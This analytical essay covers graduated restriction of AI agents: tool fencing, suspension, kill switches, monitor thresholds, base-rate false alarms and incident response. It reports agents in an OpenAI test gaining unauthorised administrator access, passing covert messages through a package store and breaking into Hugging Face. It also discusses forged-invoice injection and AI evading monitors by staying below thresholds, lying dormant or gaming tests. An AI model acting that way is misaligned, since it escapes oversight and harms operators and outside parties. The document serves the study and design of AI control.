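*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to restrict an agent's tools. An operator can revoke a tool, or "fence" it by leaving it in place but narrowing what it can reach. If a company revokes its agent's payment tool, the agent can't pay anyone. If the company fences the tool so that it can pay only existing suppliers, the agent can still pay the rent but can't pay an unknown supplier. But a fence depends on a correct guess about the fault, and this one would fail if a fraudster had changed an existing supplier's bank details.

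Sometimes a restriction has to depend on the details of each action. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. An agent can use it for routine adjustments, but setting the number to zero takes the service down.

Many restricted modes are read-only. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, describes a hospital agent that tries to open the records of patients its doctor isn't treating. The controls then stop the agent from running new queries or changing data. While staff investigate, the doctor can still use it to summarise the charts it is authorised to see and look up medical guidelines.

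Taking away an agent's most dangerous power may still leave it with a dangerous combination of others. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* uses a rule of thumb, popularised by the programmer Simon Willison and later formalised by Meta, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate with outsiders or change something. A purchasing agent that can no longer make payments can still read invoices from strangers, see suppliers' bank details and send email. A forged invoice could instruct it to email those details to an attacker, so an operator who suspects forged instructions has to disable outgoing email too.

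### Approval and suspension

Under human approval, the agent keeps all of its powers, but a person must approve each use. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a gateway between the agent and its tools holds each action and shows the reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the change.

Approving every action takes a lot of a reviewer's time. If the purchasing agent makes 60 payments and sends 140 emails a day, and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer spends almost seven hours a day checking them. Reviewers who approve nearly everything also tend to stop looking closely. *Distributional AGI Safety* adds that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its actions. Approval for every action therefore works better for a few hours than for several weeks. A less time-consuming version lets the agent only propose changes,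 which a person reviews together. For example, the purchasing agent could prepare one batch of payments a day for an accountant to release at five o'clock.

Suspension saves the agent's work along with anything wrong with the agent, including any forged invoice in its memory. It is therefore most useful while nobody knows what the fault is. Once the memory is under suspicion, stopping the agent completely and starting it afresh is safer.

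Wang and colleagues include a softer variant, in which the agent may finish its current task but can't make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it. This avoids leaving a task half done, but it's a poor choice if the current task is the problem.

Suspensions also tend to drag on. *Deliberative Curation* puts a time limit on quarantine, because permanently broken agents would otherwise keep using up reviewers' time. If the operator has not repaired the agent by the deadline, the agent moves to the ordinary ladder of sanctions. A company could similarly turn any suspension left unresolved for two days into a full stop.

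### Full stop and lockdown

A full stop has to last until someone lifts it. Many computer systems automatically restart crashed programs, and could restart an agent minutes after its operator stopped it. HUMMBL's *Kill Switch*, a commercial product, keeps the current mode in a file so that a halt survives a crash or a reboot. It has four modes: normal operation, a halt to non-critical work, a halt to everything, and a halt to everything with an alert and a snapshot of the system's state. The second mode depends on the operator's list of critical tasks, which is much easier to write before an emergency.

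Lockdown goes further because it assumes that the agent, or someone controlling it, may try to start again. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* calls its version of lockdown a "kill switch". The operator revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its running copies, cuts its network connections and ends its sessions with the gateway.

If the agent has handed work to other agents, the operator has to deal with their access too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through contracts, would have one revocation cancel every credential derived from the agent's authority, including those of its sub-agents. Where ending that authority would cause large losses, the proposal would instead narrow it on terms the parties agreed in advance.

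Some published graduated restriction schemes end with destroying the agent. *AGENTSAFE*, for example, ends with a "non-recoverable" kill switch. Using it too early could be a mistake, because the agent's memory may be the only record of why it misbehaved. Operators should copy an agent's memory and logs before deleting it.

### Why a single ranking can mislead

The levels differ in how much they slow the agent, which powers and connections they remove, how many agents they affect and how hard it is to restart. A measure can be mild in one respect and severe in another. Approval for each action ranks above restricted mode in the table because it covers everything the agent does, but it still allows payments, which restricted mode blocks. Suspending all 21 agents that share a payment service for a morning may cost the company more than locking down one of them for a week.

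Published rankings disagree for the same reason. *AGENTSAFE* ranks isolating an agent from sensitive resources above pausing it, even though an isolated agent may still be running. In *MI9*, the most severe level short of emergency termination also leaves the agent running, but in a simulated environment where its tools return realistic responses and have no outside effect. The purchasing agent would receive a confirmation from the "bank" for every payment, but no money would move. This lets the operator observe a suspect agent, but after an hour the agent's records would show payments that suppliers had never received, so the operator could not simply reconnect it.

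It would probably be better to store the rate limit, permitted tools, connections and restart conditions as separate settings, and to treat the levels as presets.

The best data on how much to stop comes from blockchains, which are shared ledgers on which programs hold and move cryptocurrency. Thieves exploit bugs in these programs, and developers have built emergency controls to stop them. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, classify the controls on two scales: who can trigger them, and how much they stop, from a single account up to the whole network. They compare designs with a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

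expected cost = C + Σ p × (T × D + B)

C is the ongoing burden of giving anyone this power, which users bear even if nobody ever exercises it. The sum runs over the possible types of incident. For each type, p is its probability, D is the damage per hour and T is the number of hours until the control contains the incident. B is the disruption that the control itself causes.

Suppose one of the 21 agents is making bad payments. The company can suspend all 21 within five minutes, which disrupts €10,000 of business, or spend an hour finding the faulty one, which disrupts only €500. If the bad payments cost €3,000 an hour, suspending every agent costs €10,250 in total and finding the faulty one costs €3,500. At €60,000 an hour, the totals are €15,000 and €60,500. Suspending every agent becomes cheaper when the losses exceed about €10,400 an hour.

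Elem and Talmon count B once per pause, however long the pause lasts, reasoning that a three-hour pause does not disrupt three times as much as a one-hour pause. That may be reasonable for a short pause on a blockchain, but a company that can't pay its suppliers for a month is in far more trouble than one that can't pay them for a day.

They also examined 52 incidents for which they could verify the timing and outcome. Narrow measures, which stopped an account or a single feature, contained the problem at least as often as broad ones and were slightly faster at the median. This is encouraging for narrow measures, but responders may have chosen them mainly when they already knew where the fault was. The median also doesn't show how fast either kind was in the largest thefts, and fewer than 50 of the 601 incidents where an emergency control could have applied account for about 80 per cent of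 the losses.

A more basic problem is that the power to pause a system can expire, as it did in one of their cases. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on blockchains. The team paused the newer pools of money but could no longer pause some older ones, because Balancer's designers had put a time limit on that power so that the pools would eventually be beyond anyone's control.

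### Ladders for models and markets

O'Brien, Ee and Williams applied the idea to the most capable AI models in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), before agents were in wide use. They list 20 measures a developer can take after releasing a model, in five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on frequency, limits on capabilities, limits on uses, and shutdown. Several are also relevant to agents, such as limiting a model's access to tools or its ability to set itself new sub-goals. A developer can combine measures, for instance by letting only outside auditors retrain a model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the measures as a spectrum and adds that they need thresholds and continuous monitoring.

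Two invented incidents in *Deployment Corrections* show how a developer might choose a level of restriction. In the first, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send per hour. This makes early agents practical for the first time, and some are used in a political destabilisation campaign. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers such as emergency services. In the second, attackers find ways past a model's safety filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but withdraws the model completely, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

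A developer's measures affect far more people than an operator's. If the developer of the model behind the purchasing agent throttles it, every company that uses that model slows down, even those whose agents are working properly. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff. They also expect shutdown to become harder as more businesses depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, when few customers relied on either.

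*MI9* applies to a single agent and any sub-agents it creates. Its four levels are closer monitoring, a block on new plans, restricted tools and the simulated environment. To help choose a level, the system scores each agent from 0 to 1 by averaging its marks for autonomy, adaptability and continuity (how much it carries over between sessions). If the purchasing agent gets 8 out of 12 for autonomy, 4 for adaptability and 9 for continuity, its score is 0.58, which puts it in the third of four tiers. Agents in higher tiers face stricter containment for the same violation.

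The score leaves out how much damage the agent could do, so a simple agent with access to €10 million would get a low score. Wang and colleagues suggest that organisations also consider business impact.

Wang and colleagues tested *MI9* on 1,033 scenarios that a language model had written. The system detected 99.8 per cent of the violations but blocked only 58 per cent of the attempts as they happened. Two combinations of existing monitoring tools blocked 12 and 2 per cent. Language models also produced the logs and graded the results, so it is hard to know how similar the results would be with real agents. The test also did not compare the four levels, so it can't show whether restricting an agent's tools contains a fault as well as isolating the agent does.

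*Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends graduated restriction to markets in which many agents trade with one another. The mildest measures make transactions more expensive or limit the request rate of particular agents or parts of the market. Stronger ones quarantine agents or disable risky classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves. The most severe measure pauses all non-essential activity.

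Raising the price of transactions throttles trivial traffic while letting an agent with an urgent task pay more and continue. It works less well on a faulty agent with plenty of money. Pausing is more complicated in a market, because an agent may have delegated parts of its task to others. The researchers therefore want the market to track delegated work, so that stopping one agent also stops the work it delegated.

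### Society-wide measures

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, considers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. It sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers local measures, up to the closure of one data centre, so it includes every level of restriction for the purchasing agent. In Class 1, authorities shut down groups of data centres, cut networks or disable autonomous robots. In Class 2, they shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity.

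Class 2 measures could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people. The paper proposes that authorities use each class only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. The principle is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both during an unprecedented crisis.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher also divides incidents by cause. In an accidental loss of control, no AI is trying to escape oversight. For example, a group of agents might react to one another faster than people can follow. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally works against human control.

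The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate escalation for adversaries. Breaking the connections that sustain such an accident ends it, so a breaker can act at once and reset quickly. An adversarial AI adapts to each measure, so officials should authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Otherwise, the AI may lie dormant and resume when they relax the restrictions.

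This advice combines two decisions that are better made separately: whether a machine or a person imposes the restriction, and how much evidence is needed to lift it.

The paper's own scenarios count against its rule for the first decision. In one, a capable AI has just escaped but has not yet made backup copies of itself. Stopping it then would be far easier than later, and waiting for authorisation could waste the opportunity. Mild early steps would also show the AI which controls it faces.

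An adversary that knows the thresholds can stay below them, or trip a breaker on purpose to disable a service. This is a reason to have people watching as well, but it doesn't justify making the first response wait for them.

Some accidents happen too slowly for a circuit breaker, because there would be no sudden change for it to detect. One example in the paper is "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over several years and lose the ability to manage without it.

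The harm a false alarm would do seems a better guide than the cause of the incident to whether software should impose a restriction automatically. A company can let software suspend its purchasing agent, since a mistake would lose it an hour's work, but nobody should let software cut a country's electricity on the same quality of evidence. Gruetzemacher partly agrees, and considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because false alarms would be so destructive.

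The second decision does depend on the cause, but a quick reset may not fix even an accidental fault. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) studies agents that summarise their earlier work to save space. Sometimes the summary keeps the goal but drops a prohibition. In one test, an agent reported that a software release was on hold and unpublished, then published it on its next turn. If an operator had paused this agent and resumed it with the same summary, the prohibition would still have been missing.

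### Telling the two apart in time

Someone watching the logs would think that agent had lied about the release. The actual explanation was in the agent's summary, which a responder might not read until much later. Gruetzemacher's paper says that recognising the difference during detection is very important, but leaves the problem for future work.

Some warning signs are stronger than others. An agent that deletes its logs or copies itself to another computer is acting against the controls themselves. Splitting a payment to get under a limit is more ambiguous.

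A responder could also give the agent's memory to a different model. If that model makes the same mistake, the memory is probably at fault. If it doesn't, the responder has learned much less, because models can act differently on the same faulty memory. In another test in *The Missing Boundary*, two models received the same defective summary of a content moderation task. One asked for permission before suspending five user accounts, and the other suspended them immediately. The second model was more careless, but this is not evidence that it was hostile.

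Another option is to restore the missing instruction and run a copy of the agent in a simulated environment like the one in *MI9*. If the copy behaves well, an accident becomes a more likely explanation. But *Deployment Corrections* points out that a deceptive AI may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. All of these checks could also take hours, but a fast incident may be over in minutes.

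The forged invoice doesn't fit either category. A human adversary is sending the purchasing agent instructions and will change them if they stop working, but the agent itself isn't resisting its operator. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* avoids the question by designing every control as if the agent were hostile, even though it considers runaway loops with no attacker the most likely harm in practice. This approach seems right for the first few minutes.

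A breaker would cut off the purchasing agent's payments and outgoing email within seconds, whatever the cause. Someone would then read the agent's memory and recent invoices before restoring anything. If an instruction had dropped out of a summary, the operator could put it back and restart the agent that afternoon. If there was a forged invoice, the operator would also have to check every other agent that had read it. If the agent had tried to get around the block and nobody could find an innocent explanation, it should stay in lockdown.

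## Signals, thresholds and false alarms

A breaker can cut off the purchasing agent's payments within seconds, but it needs a signal to act on. The security company CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for agents in November 2026. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected that it is harder to know in time which agent to stop than to stop it.

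### Counting actions and money

The simplest signal is how often an agent acts. For example, an operator might allow an agent no more than 20 tool calls in ten seconds, or 60 in a minute. These limits catch a fast loop or a burst of payments almost at once, but they miss a single large payment and can raise a false alarm when an agent is merely busy. They also miss slow loops, so some designers also cap the total number of calls per task. *AgentCity* sets this cap at 40.

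Spending limits catch faults that are expensive but not fast. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) deals with attacks that run up a victim's bill with an AI model company. An agent usually sends the model its whole conversation on every turn, so if an attacker slips in a long text once, the victim pays for it on each later turn. The strictest breaker in the paper ends the session when its cost passes $0.05, and the most relaxed one allows $0.50. The breaker blocks later calls but can't recover the cost of the turn that crossed the limit, which hardly matters at five cents. If the purchasing agent pays €400,000 to a fraudster, a limit on money already spent trips one payment too late, so a payment limit has to check each amount before the money leaves.

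The same defence measures how fast the conversation is growing. Let N be the number of tokens (the word fragments that model companies charge for) in the first turn, and Δ the increase from one turn to the next. The middle of the paper's three settings trips if

Δ > 10,000, or if Δ / N > 3 and Δ > 2,000

An agent that starts with 2,500 tokens and grows by 8,000 in one turn meets the second condition, because 8,000 is 3.2 times its starting size. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens can grow by 8,000 without meeting either condition. The minimum of 2,000 prevents false alarms in very short conversations, where one ordinary document could quadruple the total. A payments counter could combine a fixed limit, a relative limit and a minimum in the same way.

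How quickly a spending limit takes effect depends on how current its cost data is. An operator who multiplies tokens used by their price knows the cost immediately, while a cloud provider's billing page may be hours behind. A spending limit also can't catch harm that adds nothing to the bill, such as deleting a database.

### Refusals and failed repairs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person what to do. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the process.

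This trigger works well against an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, and it fires before those actions have done any harm. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* calls a spike in refused calls a strong sign that someone is trying to hijack the agent with planted instructions. But the trigger can't catch an agent that does damage with permitted actions, and it depends on sensible rules. In Anthropic's test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, so an agent would need about 5,000 actions to be wrongly blocked 20 times by chance. If a badly written rule forbids something the agent needs, though, the agent could be blocked three times in a row within a minute.

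Failed repairs are another sign of trouble. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program depends on. Each restart makes the outage worse. A breaker that counts repair attempts on the same program would stop the restarts, but slowly. If the error rate takes five minutes to settle after each restart, three failed repairs take 15 minutes. The breaker could also miss a false repair, because the error rate would also fall if the agent switched off the error reports.

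*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and servers, lists reasons to stop, including missing evidence and observations that repeatedly contradict each other. An agent in either situation is probably confused rather than hostile, so handing the problem to a person may be enough.

### Network traffic and contact between agents

An operator can record which addresses an agent normally contacts and raise an alarm when it tries new ones or tests many connections in a row. This catches an agent exploring beyond its task, usually within seconds or minutes. People may still misjudge the alarm. One such alarm at OpenAI, in June 2026, came two weeks before agents under test there broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Network monitoring also misses harm done through a permitted route, such as an email to a fraudster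 through the company's own mail service.

A tripwire is something that no legitimate task would touch, so it causes far fewer false alarms. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the isolated environments where agents run code contain no credentials, and the operating system kills any program that tries to open the folder where credentials would normally be. For the purchasing agent, the company could add an invented supplier to its database and suspend the agent if it tries to pay that supplier. The signal is immediate and almost unambiguous, but tripwires miss any misbehavior that doesn't touch them.

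Contact between agents that should be working separately can be a sign that they are sharing stolen passwords or passing on a forged instruction. Software can detect a forbidden direct message at once, but messages are much harder to detect when agents leave them in a service they all use for something else, as the OpenAI agents did with a store of software packages. Contact can also be legitimate, since OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange results through an official tool. Its planned rules for escalating incidents list unauthorised coordination between agents as one trigger, with a response that depends on severity.

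### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this "chain of thought" and raise an alarm. This is the only signal here that may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. If the purchasing agent writes that it will split a payment to get under a limit, the second model can raise an alarm before the first part is paid, whereas a payments counter would record two ordinary amounts. This check takes longer than counting calls because a model has to read the text, and a person may then have to read it too.

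*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning works well on today's models but may be fragile as training methods change. According to Fortune (2026), research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that the written reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. A monitor that reads this reasoning can also be wrong. A researcher quoted in a separate Fortune article (2026) complained that AI analysis was often mistaken, overconfident or missing key details.

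In Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, the checker sees the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. This complements a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning, which can catch harmful reasoning behind an action that looks innocent, because the checker can catch a harmful action even when the reasoning seems innocent.

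Monitors have missed between about 6 per cent and half of the dangerous behaviour in developers' own tests, according to Anthropic and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a higher miss rate than the developer had reported.

### Signals about a whole population

Some faults can be detected only by looking at many agents together. Suppose healthy agents contact an unfamiliar address in 1 per cent of sessions, and a company runs 10,000 sessions a day. About 100 sessions a day should include such a contact, and chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 30. If the total rises to 150, something has changed, even though none of the 150 sessions looks unusual on its own.

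*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several signals of this kind for markets of agents: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking most of a resource, a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools or agents, and a sudden improvement in what agents can do together.

A simple count of unauthorised messages between agents can miss a rise in serious violations. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model most involved. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply as training went on.

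Population signals are slow for small operators. A company with 50 sessions a day would need more than six months to collect the 10,000 sessions in the example above. Population signals also don't identify which agent to stop, and the cause may be harmless, such as a software update that reached every agent on the same morning. A mild restriction on all the agents, such as a rate limit, makes more sense as a first response than fully stopping any of them.

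### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and 1 per cent of the safe ones. In a million sessions, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. So only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent.

In general, if π is the share of sessions that are dangerous, T the share of those that the monitor catches and F the share of safe sessions that it wrongly flags, then:

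share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Even if the système caught every dangerous session (T = 100 per cent), only 1 per cent of alarms would be real. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut F, the share of safe sessions that trigger an alarm, from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, or one in 11,000.

Published test results usually hide this problem because the tests contain far more attacks than real life does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attackers hijacked only 2 per cent of sessions. Given one attacked session and one safe one, one detector scored the attacked session higher 88 per cent of the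 time, which is a good result on a standard measure. At the 2 per cent rate, it would still raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows the same effect in a detector of failed tasks. Nearly all of the detector's flags were correct when 87 per cent of the test runs were failures. The expected share of correct flags drops to 25 per cent if one run in 20 fails, and to 6 per cent if one in 100 does.

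A false alarm is more likely in a long session, because a monitor that checks every action has more chances to be wrong. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for signs that an agent is about to leak information. At a nominal rate of one flag per 20 calls, 59 per cent of sessions had at least one flag. A designer who wants to halt whole sessions therefore has to set the false-alarm limit per session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) similarly defines false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

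By default, *AgentCity* freezes an agent whose output is more than two standard deviations from normal. If the distances from normal follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of healthy outputs exceed that limit, so a healthy agent that produces 40 outputs has a 60 per cent chance of being frozen by mistake.

### Setting the threshold

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends starting from the number of alarms staff can handle. If a company runs 10,000 sessions a day and has time to investigate 20, it can flag about 0.2 per cent of them. It can find the threshold that flags this share from ordinary logs, without examples of real attacks, because nearly all sessions are safe.

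Some monitors can't meet a low limit on false alarms at any threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that many monitors give only a few distinct scores. If a monitor rates danger from 1 to 10 and scores 3 per cent of safe sessions as 10, even a threshold of 10 flags that 3 per cent.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39 and 58 per cent of the alarms from widely used monitors were false. It also found that true and false alarms often had similar scores, so ranking alarms by score may not help tell them apart.

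An operator should also measure error rates on its own agents. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one set of agent records, and none did better than guessing on a second set. One of these types of detector was almost perfect on the second set when trained on records from it. The ranking of the detectors could also reverse when agents used tools that were absent from the training data.

### Choosing a level

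When real alarms are this rare, a full stop for every alarm is usually a mistake, and so is ignoring them all. To choose a level of restriction, the operator can calculate pL + C for each level and pick the one with the smallest total, where p is the chance that the alarm is real, L is the loss that would remain at that level if it is, and C is the loss caused by imposing the level. Unlike Elem and Talmon's formula, which compares designs before anything has happened, this rule applies to a single alarm, so the operator incurs C even if the alarm is false.

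With invented figures for an agent that can do up to $1 million of damage, the rule gives these results.

| Level | L | C | pL + C at p = 0.9% | pL + C at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $9,000 | $500,000 |
| Read-only | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1,900 | $51,000 |
| Full stop | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,090 | $25,000 |

At p = 0.9 per cent, the figure from the base-rate example, read-only is the cheapest choice even though the alarm is almost certainly false. A full stop becomes cheaper than read-only when p exceeds its extra cost divided by the extra loss it prevents, which is $19,000 / $90,000, or about 21 per cent. By the same calculation, read-only is better than doing nothing whenever p is above about 0.11 per cent.

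Over the million sessions, putting the agent in read-only mode at each of the 10,089 alarms would cost about $10 million and prevent about $81 million of losses. Stopping it completely each time would cost about $202 million and prevent $89 million.

Making false alarms less disruptive is often easier than improving the monitor. In Anthropic's auto mode, a false alarm blocks one action, and the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way. Anthropic notes that even a 0.4 per cent rate of false alarms would be a serious problem if each one ended the session.

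### When the loss is catastrophic or unknown

If every L in the table were a thousand times larger, a full stop would be the best choice whenever p exceeded about 0.02 per cent, or one chance in 4,700. The operator should then stop the agent at every alarm, although more than 99 per cent of them would be false. Few organisations could keep this up, and someone would probably turn the monitor off after the first few hundred needless stops. A company in this position should make stops less disruptive, get better evidence, or decide that the agent shouldn't have such a dangerous power.

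The rule is still useful when nobody knows L. At p = 0.9 per cent, a full stop is worth its extra $19,000 if it would prevent at least $2.1 million more damage than read-only mode would, so the operator only has to judge whether the difference would reach that amount.

That judgement should be based on the average loss, which can be very different from the typical one. Suppose an agent in read-only mode would usually do $50,000 of damage, but has a 1 per cent chance of leaking secrets worth $500 million. The average loss is just over $5 million, so a full stop is the better choice.

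The rule fails if someone treats L as infinite, because any chance of harm then justifies the strictest level permanently. It can also fail when people's lives depend on the agent, because stopping it may itself be catastrophic.

### Combining signals

A second, independent signal can change p greatly. In the base-rate example, the monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a dangerous session as a safe one, so one flag shortens the odds from 9,999 to 1 against danger to about 111 to 1 against. If another monitor has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, a second flag multiplies the odds of danger by 90 again. This raises the chance that the session is dangerous to about 45 per cent, which is high enough for a full stop under the figures above.

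However, the monitors' mistakes are often related. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms because it responds to the same features of the same text, its alarm raises p only from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent. A payments counter and a reasoning monitor should therefore make a better pair than two reasoning monitors.

Requiring two signals before restricting an agent means missing more real faults. If two independent monitors each catch 90 per cent of dangerous sessions, both will flag only 81 per cent of them. It makes sense to let either signal trigger a restriction that causes little disruption, but to require both for a more disruptive one.

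A second check can be useful even when it isn't independent, if it is more careful. In Anthropic's auto mode, a quick first check wrongly flags 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. The same model then reasons through each flagged action at length, which reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4 per cent but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The slow check runs only on flagged actions, so it adds little overhead. Similarly, *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a security gateway whose first layer applies fixed rules and sends only about 14 per cent of its traffic on to an AI model.

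### Separate limits for tripping and resetting

If a restriction switches on when an agent reaches 60 payments an hour and switches off as soon as the rate falls below 60, a rate that hovers around 60 will switch it on and off repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. Each switch interrupts work and sends staff another alarm, and they soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The usual remedy for flapping is to set the reset limit well below the trip limit and lift the restriction only after the signal has stayed below the reset limit for a while. For example, a restriction could start at 60 payments an hour and end only after the rate has stayed below 30 an hour for half an hour. A wider gap between the limits reduces flapping but keeps a healthy agent restricted for longer.

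The reset must depend on a signal that the restriction doesn't suppress, such as the number of payments the agent tries to make. Once the purchasing agent has lost its power to pay, its rate of completed payments is zero, which would be mistaken for normal behavior. The breaker would reset after half an hour, the agent would work through its backlog, and the breaker would trip again.

Repeated trips are themselves a signal. By default, *AgentCity* escalates after three freezes within a 20-minute window. A company could let its agent reset automatically once but require a person to look into a second trip on the same day.

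*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends varying the limits and hiding them from agents, so that the agents can't learn to stay just below them. This should also weaken any magnet effect.

### Automatic or human decisions

The rule for choosing a level also suggests that software should impose the low levels, since they are worth using on weak evidence. A full stop is justified only when p is fairly high, and people should normally make that decision because they can often raise or lower p by investigating.

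People are poor at routine checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study the company commissioned, in which a research firm hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful in a test environment than with their own files, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap between the testers and auto mode.

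More encouragingly, the same article reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. People seem to pay more attention when a decision is larger and comes up less often. That supports letting people decide when to stop an agent completely, provided the lower levels of restriction filter out most of the false alarms first.

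The main objection to this division is that some harm happens faster than people can respond. Suppose the agent is already in read-only mode, and a person needs some time to find out whether the alarm is real. Let H be the extra harm that a real fault would do in that time. An immediate full stop wastes C if the alarm is false, and waiting costs H if it is real. Software should therefore stop the agent without waiting when

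pH > (1 − p)C

With p at 0.9 per cent and C at $20,000, waiting is better unless H is above about $2.2 million. Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute, a rate that would give a person about 13 seconds to act before losses reached that limit. If two independent signals raise p to 45 per cent, the limit drops to about $24,000, and software should stop many more agents by itself.

Staff can still make this decision, but they have to make it in advance by specifying which combinations of signals allow software to order a full stop. They can also decide what happens if nobody answers. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, and it is building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. For the purchasing agent, five minutes might be a reasonable limit during the day, and the company could skip the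 wait at night, when an answer is unlikely.

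## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: when the alarms came and what was stopped

OpenAI adopted its 30-minute rule after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers outside the test, and some guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

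OpenAI's staff received alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Almost everything known about how they responded comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, when none of the alarms came.

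The responders didn't know a breach was coming when they made these decisions, so any account of what a graduated scheme would have advised relies on hindsight.

### 27 June: an alarm with an explanation

In late May, before the first alarm, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents in an internal store of software packages, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to have access. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they should have.

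On 27 June, a security tool detected a program trying many connections in a row inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were also using the package store as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a likely one is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things, so an alarm about probing could look like a sign that the test was working. Although the test explained the alarm, the package store was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nobody had given the agents permission to use it that way.

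The mildest useful response would have been to cut the run's connection to the store. Changing its permissions might not have worked, because agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before. OpenAI discovered this only in July. Responders could also have suspended the run and kept its state for investigation. Advising suspension would probably have been right, because no customer depended on the test and even a small chance of serious harm would have justified a day's delay.

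Suspending one run might not have been enough, because agents in other runs used the same store. The store was the smallest part of the system that contained the whole fault.

### 5 to 7 July: a lockdown with a quick release

The agents' activity overloaded the package store, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took the store offline, preserved its data and revoked the agents' credentials.

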